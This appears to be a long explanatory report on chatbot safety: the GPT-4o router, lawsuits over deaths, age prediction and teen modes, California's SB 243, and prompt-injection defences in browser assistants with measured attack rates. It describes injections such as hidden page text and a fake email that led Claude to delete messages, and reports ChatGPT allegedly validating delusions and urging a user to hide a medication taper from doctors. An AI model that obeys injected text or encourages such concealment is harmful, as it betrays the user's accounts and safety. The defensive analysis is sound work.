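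### Switched without being asked

OpenAI began testing its router in September 2025, and people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that some replies no longer sounded like it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged the "strong reactions" in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He explained that the router chooses a model for each message, that any switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if asked.

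Users complained with good reason, since many were paying for a particular model and could ask about the change only if they noticed it. The router will also make mistakes, so an adult writing about grief or a novelist writing a sad scene may lose their chosen model for no good reason. A sudden change of tone just after a painful disclosure could also hurt a person in real distress.

The case for switching is that GPT-4o was poorly suited to the conversations in which people were most attached to it. *DelusionEval* found that it endorsed delusions about 30 times as often as GPT-5.4. Someone losing touch with reality is also badly placed to judge which model is safer. But these are better reasons for switching models than for doing so without telling the user. A short message saying that another model had answered, and why, would have kept most of the protection. Its main drawback is that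 it would tell users the software had classed them as distressed, which some would find intrusive.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, which ended this dispute. A later lawsuit raises doubts about how much the router covered. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that a woman with severe epilepsy died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her medicine. Her parents allege that GPT-4o planned how she would reduce her dose in January and at times encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. The New York Times counted at least 158 times when she expressed concern. If the allegation is true, either the router failed to recognise these conversations as sensitive or OpenAI hadn't designed it for medical danger. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said newer models are better at recognising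 when someone needs urgent attention.

### Where the lawsuits stand

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate 12 California cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', so that one court could manage them together (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the petition and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over. The plaintiffs who asked for coordination allege that ChatGPT's memory, humanlike manner, flattery and constant availability fostered a harmful dependence, and that OpenAI released it without reasonable testing or warnings.

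By August, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing the ChatGPT product liability cases. He appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). These procedural steps don't decide whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

In a separate federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. Judge Seeborg let the case continue alongside the state cases. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he wrote that whether the chatbot's design caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused her son's suicide.

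On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Florida had done so in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety while its products were harmful. In the same week, private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco, and their lawyers expect these to join the coordinated cases.

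The families suing OpenAI have to link ChatGPT's design to a particular death, and OpenAI can point to the user's history or a breach of its terms. The states' main claim depends more on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew at the time. OpenAI can cite its August 2025 statement as a public warning about long conversations, while the plaintiffs can ask how long the company had known about the weakness before publishing it.

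## Safeguards for users under 18

Adam Raine, 16, used the same version of ChatGPT as adults. Three weeks after his parents sued OpenAI, the company announced that it would build a system to identify minors and give them a more restricted version. According to OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), the company puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflict. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, went further that autumn and stopped offering minors open-ended chat.

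Both approaches depend on identifying which users are minors, but a child who wants the adult product can enter an earlier year of birth.

### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the signals its model uses: the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics the user talks about. The model has to combine many signals because each is weak evidence on its own. For example, someone who asks about algebra at four in the afternoon could be a pupil, a parent or a maths teacher.

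The prediction can overrule the date of birth that a user entered at sign-up. It can also change, so an adult who has used the full version for months may get an email about a move to the teen version. The account stays open, but ChatGPT reduces the user's exposure to:

- bloody or graphic violence
- online dares that could get a teenager hurt
- role play with a sexual, romantic or violent theme
- scenes of self-harm
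- material that mocks people's bodies or encourages harmful diets and unrealistic ideals of beauty

OpenAI gives users the teen version of ChatGPT when its model can't estimate their age with confidence or has too little information.

A hypothetical example shows the consequences of such a choice. A product has 100 million accounts, 10 million of which belong to minors. Its age predictor correctly flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

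- Minors missed: 10% of 10 million = 1 million
- Adults restricted: 5% of 90 million = 4.5 million
- Share of restricted accounts that belong to minors: 9 / (9 + 4.5) = 67%

Most flags are correct here because minors are far more common than people planning an attack, but a third of the people in the teen version are still adults. If the company lowers the threshold so that it flags 97% of minors and 15% of adults, it misses only 300,000 minors but restricts 13.5 million adults. For each additional minor it finds, about 13 more adults lose full access.

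Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, pointed out in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI hasn't published the real error rates of its age-detection system. The one available figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, cited in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which said the system at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With around 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT each week, that would be about 12 million people. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof.

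The 12% figure says little about the quality of the predictor without the matching rate for adults, and it may be out of date.

The harm from failing to identify a minor depends on what the adult version allows. The Journal's report covered OpenAI's planned "adult mode", which would have allowed erotic text chats and relied on age prediction to keep teenagers out. OpenAI's advisory council on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan, partly because members expected minors to get access. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that OpenAI postponed the feature indefinitely in March 2026, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems.

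### Proving that you are an adult

An adult placed in the teen version can appeal through Persona, a company that checks identities. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both. OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days of the check. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age predictions on the account.

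Appeals correct errors only for adults wrongly flagged as minors, because a 15-year-old whom the model classifies as an adult has no reason to appeal. If half the wrongly flagged adults in the example verified their age, 2.25 million of them would regain full access, but the million missed minors would still be classified as adults.

Some adults resented having to appeal. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes users who were stuck with the teen filters and felt that the process for removing them invaded their privacy. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* criticized OpenAI for calling the selfie check "fast" and "simple" without clearly labelling it as biometrics or facial recognition.

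OpenAI responds that users in the teen version don't have to verify their age unless the law or a separate notice requires it. That is a reasonable answer for someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes, but it is less help to a novelist writing a violent scene. People who object to the age prediction itself have a harder choice. According to the help page, they can end it by verifying with Persona, so they can either let OpenAI analyse their habits or show another company their face or passport. The page also gives an email address for objections.

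Users' right to appeal an age classification has also become less clear. In January, OpenAI promised that wrongly classified users would "always" have a quick way to confirm their age. According to its current help page, availability varies by account. OpenAI still guarantees the age check to adults whom an updated prediction has moved into the teen version, but tells others to see whether their account offers it.

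### What ChatGPT for Teens added

Content restrictions had a poor record before 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers. ChatGPT typically warned them against risky behaviour, then gave detailed plans for drug use, severe diets or self-injury.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which serves users aged 13 to 17. Teenagers don't need a new account, because ChatGPT switches them over if they give an age in that range or the system predicts that they are under 18. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) gives 8 September as the expected date for full availability in Australia.

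Much of the new version concerns schoolwork. ChatGPT already had a Study Mode, which leads students through a problem with questions instead of giving them the solution. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes reminders that point teenagers to Study Mode when they seem to want a finished assignment. Parents or teenagers can also set Study Hours, when Study Mode is on by default.

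OpenAI also tightened its rules on how ChatGPT presents itself. It had already blocked romantic and sexual role play with minors. Under the new rules, ChatGPT should also avoid romantic language, refrain from encouraging emotional dependence and never imply that it has feelings or consciousness. These rules address the risk that a teenager becomes attached to a chatbot through innocent conversations, which a list of forbidden subjects would not prevent.

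Other additions include a warning before a teenager uploads a sensitive image and alerts to parents about eating disorders. OpenAI's system cards now also include tests of how its models treat users under 18.

### Parental controls

ChatGPT has had parental controls since autumn 2025. A parent and a teenager must both agree to link their accounts. The parent can then block ChatGPT during quiet hours, switch off voice, image generation or memory, and decide whether OpenAI may train on the conversations. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) notes that parents can't read the chats through these controls. It adds that some changes apply only to new conversations, so tightening a setting may not affect a chat already under way.

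Josh Golin, who runs the child-safety group Fairplay, told Engadget that the great majority of parents never use parental controls, in part because companies make them hard to find. The Cybersafety Research Center found some support for this when it tested 86 safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, as 51 either didn't work as described or were difficult to use. Golin would prefer strict default settings that parents could loosen.

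OpenAI's Ann O'Leary said that the teen version should be safe even for families who don't use the parental controls. Its content limits apply to everyone who uses it, but OpenAI sends alerts only to parents with linked accounts. When Engadget asked what OpenAI would do if a teenager without a linked parent wrote about an eating disorder in a dangerous way, the company gave no clear answer.

### Do the alerts arrive?

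OpenAI has staff review each automated flag, as it does for messages to trusted contacts, and aims to alert the parent within an hour of the teenager's message. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who studies eating disorders at Washington University in St. Louis, supports extending alerts to those illnesses because one of the most effective treatments for adolescents relies on the family. She acknowledges that some parents are part of the problem.

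Golin wanted OpenAI to try the alerts on a smaller group first, to learn whether they are accurate and whether they leave teenagers better off. He also doubted that OpenAI had enough reviewers and asked how many chats the reviewers see each day. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said on CNN that the company has enough staff. Another difficulty, Torney said, is that teenagers in the Netherlands or Singapore talk about distress differently from those in the United States.

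Earlier test results justified doubts about ChatGPT's alerts to parents. In November 2025, Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT explicit messages about suicide and self-harm from a test account. Alerts took between 24 and more than 48 hours to reach the parent, and sometimes never came. In August 2026, Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed what OpenAI hadn't disclosed, including how long alerts take, how often the system fails to send one and how many families have linked their accounts.

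The organisation's Youth AI Safety Institute then ran a larger test, sending more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its researchers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. According to Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026), none of these accounts produced an alert during sessions of up to an hour. The wider testing produced four alerts, all from accounts with longer histories.

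OpenAI told the institute afterwards that accounts must have been linked for three hours before parents can receive alerts. This explains some of the failures, but the institute said that some of its accounts had been linked for longer. The rule also leaves a gap, because parents may link the accounts on the evening they become worried.

The length of the sessions is another weakness of the test, because an alert about a message near the end of a session could arrive after the session ended and still meet OpenAI's target. This can't explain every missing alert, however. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, writes for the institute that even an hour of talk about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder brought no alert.

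ChatGPT also failed to direct the user to crisis services in more than a quarter of the cases where the researchers thought it should have. This finding doesn't depend on linked accounts. The reported results don't cover false alarms, so they can't show how many unnecessary alerts parents would receive if OpenAI made the system more sensitive.

ChatGPT's study features were easy to bypass. Researchers could exit parent-set Study Hours by deleting the prefix "@study" from the message box, and students could skip the tutoring by choosing "Show me the answer". Fowler argues that OpenAI should limit ChatGPT to adults until it fixes the teen version.

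### Character.AI's ban

Character.AI tried improving its safeguards for teenagers before it excluded them from open-ended chat. In 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy sued the company over his suicide, which followed months of conversations with one of its characters. The company responded by tightening limits on what minors could do, adding moderation and improving its detection of talk about self-harm, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*.

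More families sued over the following year. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the mother's case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and gradually reduced that limit to zero. The day before the announcement, two US senators had introduced a bill to keep minors away from AI companions.

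In the statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), Character.AI said that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If the danger lies in a long, intimate relationship with an invented character, a better filter won't remove it. OpenAI, by contrast, lets the conversation continue but tries to prevent the same kind of relationship with rules against romantic language and claims of feeling.

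A ban also has fewer drawbacks on Character.AI than it would on ChatGPT. Character.AI mainly offers entertainment and companionship, and SiliconANGLE put the affected group at about 2 million of the platform's 20 million users. About a quarter of US teenagers were using ChatGPT for schoolwork at the start of 2025, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited by Engadget.

Character.AI checks ages in stages. At first, it estimated them from the kinds of characters a user chose to talk to, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. *Character.AI is closing the door on under-18 users* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an in-house tool combined with outside services such as Persona. If those aren't enough, the company can ask for a face scan or an identity document.

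Errors in age prediction matter more under this system than under ChatGPT's. The 4.5 million adults misclassified in the earlier example would lose open-ended conversation entirely, while on ChatGPT they would lose some kinds of content. The million minors the predictor missed would still have access to a product that the company considers unsuitable for them. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child-safety advocates were pleased with the decision, although the planned age checks had already raised questions.

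Minors on Character.AI can still read their old chats and make images, within limits. The company also introduced Stories, interactive fiction in which the user chooses between paths instead of talking freely to a character. This format keeps some of the storytelling that attracted teenagers while giving them much less opportunity to confide in a character.

eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists the ban as being in force from 25 November 2025. Evidence of its effect on teenagers is much thinner. The number of users who lost access is a measure of the ban's reach, and it can't show how many minors passed as adults, moved to a less careful service or felt better without the characters. A useful study would follow the same teenagers before and after the ban and record where they went.

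### What the law requires

Meetali Jain, a lawyer and the executive director of Tech Justice Law, argued that nobody can hold OpenAI to its promises if the company polices itself (So, 2026, *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*). California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, provides some outside enforcement. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. Customer service bots and some video game characters are exempt.

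The law requires the operator of a companion chatbot to:

- tell users that they are talking to software, if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- have and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services
- warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors
- remind users whom it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
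- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct

From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

SB 243 doesn't ban minors from open-ended chat, so Character.AI's policy is much stricter than the law. The law also doesn't require companies to check ages. Its duties specific to minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, which gives a careless company a reason not to find out. Annual reports must state how many times a chatbot referred someone to crisis services, but that count doesn't show how many people needed a referral and didn't get one.

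Rules elsewhere emphasize age checks more. Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require AI companion services to protect children from sexual and self-harm material, using age checks where necessary. In Italy, ChatGPT users must verify their age. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* explains that the company deactivates accounts whose owners miss the deadline, though owners can recover their accounts by completing a check. Courts can also impose duties, as when a New Mexico court ordered Meta in August 2026 to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those involving AI chatbots.

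From January 2027, another California law, AB 1043, is due to require operating systems to ask for the user's age when someone sets up a device, and to pass an age bracket to the apps. A parent who sets up a child's phone could then give the correct age once, without a selfie or an analysis of the child's conversations. But if a child borrowed a parent's tablet, the apps on it would still receive an adult age bracket.

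## Prompt-injection defences in browser assistants

A browser assistant opens web pages to carry out a user's request, so much of the text it acts on comes from people who don't use the product. Age checks, which try to establish who is typing, don't address this problem.

A language model receives the user's request and the web page as one stream of text. The software can mark where the request ends and the page begins, but the model has learned to treat the two differently only from examples, and it sometimes fails. Suppose someone asks an assistant for the opening hours of three cafés, and one café's page contains a harmless prompt injection, an instruction to AI assistants to call that café the best in town. The instruction is in white letters on a white background, so the user can't see it, but the model reads it with the rest of the page and may add the compliment to its answer.

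Injections are more dangerous in a browser where the user is logged in to accounts. Browsers normally keep websites apart, so that code on a recipe site can't read the email in the next tab. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, warns that an assistant working across sites can undo this separation if an attacker takes control of the assistant. The assistant can both read and send email through accounts that are already open. Filters that look for harmful requests offer little protection, because an attacker's request to forward a document or delete a message can look just like one from the user.

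### The defences in Claude for Chrome

In August 2025, Anthropic began a pilot of Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude see pages, click buttons and fill in forms. The first testers were 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a test in which a fake security email led Claude to delete the user's messages without asking. Anthropic ran this test before it added new defences. It has since renamed the product Claude in Chrome and opened it to all paying users.

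Training is meant to make the model itself resist prompt injections. Anthropic puts injections into simulated web pages and uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply. Attacks that succeed against a current model go into a library, which the company uses to train later models and filters.

Classifiers also scan web content before Claude acts on it. Newer versions use probes, as do the weapons filters described earlier. When a probe detects a likely injection, the software warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, to check with the user. A false positive at this step therefore leaves the user with little more than an extra question to answer.

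According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, a classifier added later compares each action Claude is about to take, such as opening a site or entering text, with the user's original request and blocks the action if the two don't match.

Other defences limit where Claude can go. Users can grant or withdraw access to each website. During the pilot, Anthropic also blocked financial services, adult content and pirated material. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still lists adult and piracy sites as blocked, but Claude now asks for permission before it opens a financial site. Anthropic advises against using Claude to manage financial accounts but now leaves the decision to users.

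The rules on Claude's actions have become stricter. In the pilot, Claude asked before publishing, buying something or sharing personal data. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* now bans it from making purchases, creating accounts, or permanently deleting emails or files, whatever the user's settings. Claude must still ask before entering potentially sensitive information into a page. The ban on deletion covers the kind of deletion caused by the fake security email in 2025. The guide also bans following instructions from emails or web content, but no simple rule can enforce this because the model or a classifier must first recognise the instruction.

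### What Anthropic measured

For the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. The safeguards also reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero on a separate set covering four types of attack specific to browsers, such as invisible form fields and text in a tab's title.

Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic had run the tests in an experimental autonomous mode, in which Claude asked for approval much less often, so users in the normal mode had more chances to stop an attack. Automatic approval has since become the default in the side panel that most subscribers get, so tests without a person approving each step are now closer to ordinary use.

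In November 2025, Anthropic reported results from a different test, in which an automated attacker tried and combined techniques known to work, with 100 attempts in each test environment. Claude Opus 4.5 followed 8.0% of the injections it encountered without added safeguards, 7.6% with the pilot's safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. For the older Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%. The pilot's safeguards therefore did little against this attacker. The fall from the earlier test's 11.2% to 1.4% doesn't measure progress, because both the attacks and the models had changed.

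Anthropic replaced its test again in 2026. No attack in the old test, which dated from the pilot, succeeded against Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without the probes and classifiers, so Anthropic could no longer use it to tell which safeguards helped. The new test uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers.

| Test | Model | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
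| Pilot, August 2025 | Claude for Chrome | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Automated attacker, November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Professional red-teamers' attacks, 2026 | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Professional red-teamers' attacks, 2026 | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

The two rows for Opus 4.5 show that the best safeguards of November 2025 stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that succeeded without them in that month's test, but only about a twentieth in the 2026 test. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic had also changed the grading and let the model reason before acting. Still, the gap suggests that the safeguards worked mainly against attacks Anthropic already knew.

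With the newer probes and the action check, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and judged them all low severity. Since Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, the difference between them may well be due to chance.

These percentages cover only injections that reached the model. An assistant that never opens a malicious page is safe from it, and Opus 4.5 encountered fewer attacks than the newer models. A user's risk therefore also depends on how widely the assistant browses.

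Results showing no successful attacks also need some caution. Opus 5's system card reports none in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, that result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

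### Why 1% is still a lot

An attacker can try more than once, and the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The table also includes a rate of 0.08% because Anthropic reports a success rate below that for known techniques against Opus 4.8 in an internal test.

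| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.08% | 0.08% | 7.7% | 55% |

Real attempts aren't independent. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, published in The Decoder, reports Gray Swan's earlier results for Opus 4.5. A single very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would rise to 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Presumably some targets gave way quickly while others resisted almost every attack, so repetition helped less and less. Assuming independence therefore overestimates the risk to one well-defended target, although a 63% failure rate is still high.

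An attacker may not care which assistant follows an injection, and putting one on a public page takes the same effort however many assistants read it. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains an injection, and a million users each have an assistant that reads 50 pages a day. Each assistant would encounter about 1.8 injections a year. At a success rate of 1%, each user's risk over the year would be under 2%, which most people wouldn't notice, but about 18,000 injections would work across all users.

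### Google's action checker

In December 2025, Google published its design for Gemini in Chrome. Gemini reads the pages and proposes each action. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks whether the action serves the user's goal and approves or rejects it. Parker explains that the critic sees only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content, so text hidden on a page can't influence it directly. After a rejection, Gemini has to change its plan, and it can return control to the user if it keeps failing.

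If the café's page had contained an instruction to send an email, the critic could have rejected the action, because sending email has nothing to do with opening hours. It couldn't have removed the false compliment, because the compliment involves no action. It may also miss an action of the right kind with the wrong details. For example, if the user asks Gemini to send a colleague a file and an injection changes only which file is sent, the action still resembles the request. Anthropic's action check has access to the latest screenshot, which gives it more context for such cases but also exposes it to the attacker's text.

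Google also limits which sites the assistant can use for each task. The full design has one list of sites that Gemini may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A gate that doesn't see page content decides whether a new site is relevant enough to add. Chrome can leave out parts of a page that come from unrelated sites, such as advertisements, so Gemini never reads them. Google began with a simpler version that tracked only the sites where Gemini may act, to see how the limits affected people's tasks before tightening them.

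Some of Chrome's checks follow fixed rules. A web address can carry private information to whoever runs the site, so Chrome lets Gemini open an address Gemini has written only if that address is already known and public. Gemini must ask the user before continuing when a site is on a fixed list of sensitive sites, which includes banking and medical ones. It must also ask before signing in with a saved password, which the model never receives. For purchases and messages, Chrome relies on a less certain process to recognise that the action is sensitive, and Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause".

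Parker gives no attack-success rates, so outsiders can't compare this design with Anthropic's. Google does offer researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches.

### ChatGPT's browsers and Lockdown Mode

OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025. According to Fortune (2025), its agent could work in a "logged out mode", without access to the user's accounts, and a "Watch Mode" was meant to keep users attentive when the agent acted on sensitive sites. Working logged out prevents an injection from making the agent send email from the user's account, but it also prevents the agent from handling the user's email or calendar.

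For tasks that do need an account, OpenAI relied heavily on training. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack the browser's agent. The attacker proposed an injection, received a simulation of how the agent would reason and act, then revised the injection and tried again. In one attack, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The company still considered prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and it did not publish how often attacks succeeded before or after the update.

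Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026. In October, OpenAI moved its agent features into a ChatGPT extension for Chrome, which can act on sites where the user is already signed in, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. The ChatGPT desktop app also has a built-in browser, which OpenAI recommends for public pages. It keeps its browsing data separate from the user's Chrome profile, so it works rather like logged-out mode until the user signs in to a site.

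Lockdown Mode is a much stricter option. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presented it in February for organisations that handle sensitive data, and personal accounts began to get it in June. It closes the routes by which private information could leave ChatGPT, rather than trying to recognise an injection. For example, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so it sends no live request that an attacker could receive.

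ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode disables live browsing, Deep Research, images from the web, file downloads and Agent Mode. It therefore protects users from a hijacked agent mainly by making the agent unavailable. OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode.

Even with Lockdown Mode on, an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can distort an answer. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* also notes that the setting doesn't change network access in Codex. People can use the Chrome extension from a Codex chat, so the setting may not cover everything they do with ChatGPT.

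| Defence | What the user loses |
|---|---|
| Claude's banned actions | Help with buying things, opening accounts and permanent deletion |
| Claude's automatic action check | Part of the usage allowance, and some privacy, since Anthropic can keep the screenshot it checked |
| Chrome's critic and site limits | Parts of some pages, and tasks that the checks wrongly stop |
| ChatGPT's logged-out mode in Atlas | Any task that needs an account |
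| ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode | Live browsing, the agent and several other features |

### People who always click "Allow"

A confirmation protects the user only if the assistant asks and the user refuses. In the OpenAI tests described earlier, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases that called for it. If it asks equally often about actions an attacker induces, and a careful user rejects 90% of those requests, confirmations stop about 82% of the actions (0.91 × 0.90), compared with none for a user who approves everything.

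People have good reason to fall into the habit of approving requests automatically. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in 10,000 results from an attack. The user would see a malicious request about once every 500 days, after approving thousands of legitimate ones. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic describe their confirmations in some detail, but those accounts don't include refusal rates.

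Users can judge a confirmation request much more easily when it names the recipient and the attached file than when it is a general question about whether to continue. OpenAI advises people to check exactly what information the assistant is about to share. It also warns against broad instructions, such as telling the agent to take whatever action is needed, because they give hidden instructions more room to redirect it. Broad instructions probably weaken action checkers too, since almost anything an assistant does in an inbox could count as following an instruction to deal with email.

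Another remedy is to ask the user for approval less often. In Claude's automatic mode, a classifier handles routine actions, and Claude goes back to asking about each step if the classifier keeps blocking it. Users may pay more attention when they are asked less often, but they then depend on the classifier for every action they aren't asked about. Claude also has a mode that neither asks the user nor checks actions, which Anthropic recommends only when the user completely trusts everything involved in the task.

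The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, gives users a similar choice. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that by default the agent asks before using each website. Users can instead let ChatGPT approve sites after it checks their relevance and risk, or allow all sites, which OpenAI discourages. Consequential actions need a separate confirmation under every setting, so approving a website does not also approve a payment there.

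### Limiting access or detecting attacks

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, favours limiting what an assistant can do over trying to detect injections. To steal information, an attacker needs an assistant with what he calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. He thinks the last is the easiest to remove without making the product useless. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode removes it with fixed rules, whereas a clever enough injection might fool an AI model used for detection. He infers from Lockdown Mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from extracting data.

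The results for Opus 4.5 support his argument. New attacks got past almost all of the detection that had worked in November 2025, but rewording an injection doesn't help an attacker if the software has no way to send the data. Fixed limits can still have flaws. Check Point Research found a way round Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI then patched, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. Such a flaw is usually easier to fix permanently than a model's tendency to follow injected instructions.

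Limiting which websites an assistant can use may not help, because the attack and the target can be on the same site. An assistant restricted to a user's email site can still read a malicious message from a stranger and follow its instructions to forward a confidential one. Chrome's site lists wouldn't prevent this, so Google has to rely on the critic, the page classifier and the user's confirmation before sending. An assistant that could write drafts but not send them would be safer, though its user would have to open and send every reply.

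Assistants that act in people's own accounts are therefore hard to protect without detection. Limits are still the better foundation, because they restrict what an undetected attack can do. Some limits cause the user little inconvenience. Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile with no access to banking, health or government accounts. The password manager 1Password can fill in a login for Claude without revealing the password to it. With both measures in place, a hijacked assistant could still misuse the account it had just logged in to, but it couldn't pass on the password or reach the user's bank.

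## A talking toy built on another company's model

Most companies that sell a product with a chatbot inside rent the model from a provider through an API, a connection over which the product sends text and receives the model's answer. The provider controls the model's training, so these companies can't retrain it when an attack succeeds, the way Anthropic and Google can with their own models. They can still choose their customers, write the model's instructions and decide which extra checks to add.

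FoloToy, a company based in Singapore, built its $99 teddy bear, Kumma, to run on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. In November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests in which Kumma talked about sex at length and explained where to find knives.

### How the testers questioned the toys

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys for less than $200 each. They were Kumma; Miko 3, a small robot with a screen; Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio and unrelated to xAI's chatbot; and Robot MINI, which couldn't stay connected to the internet long enough for a full test.

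The testers asked about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, and told each toy that they had to leave. They asked questions at the start of a conversation and again later, in sessions that lasted ten minutes to an hour. No children took part. The toys' answers also varied between attempts, so the results show what the toys could do but not how often they did it.

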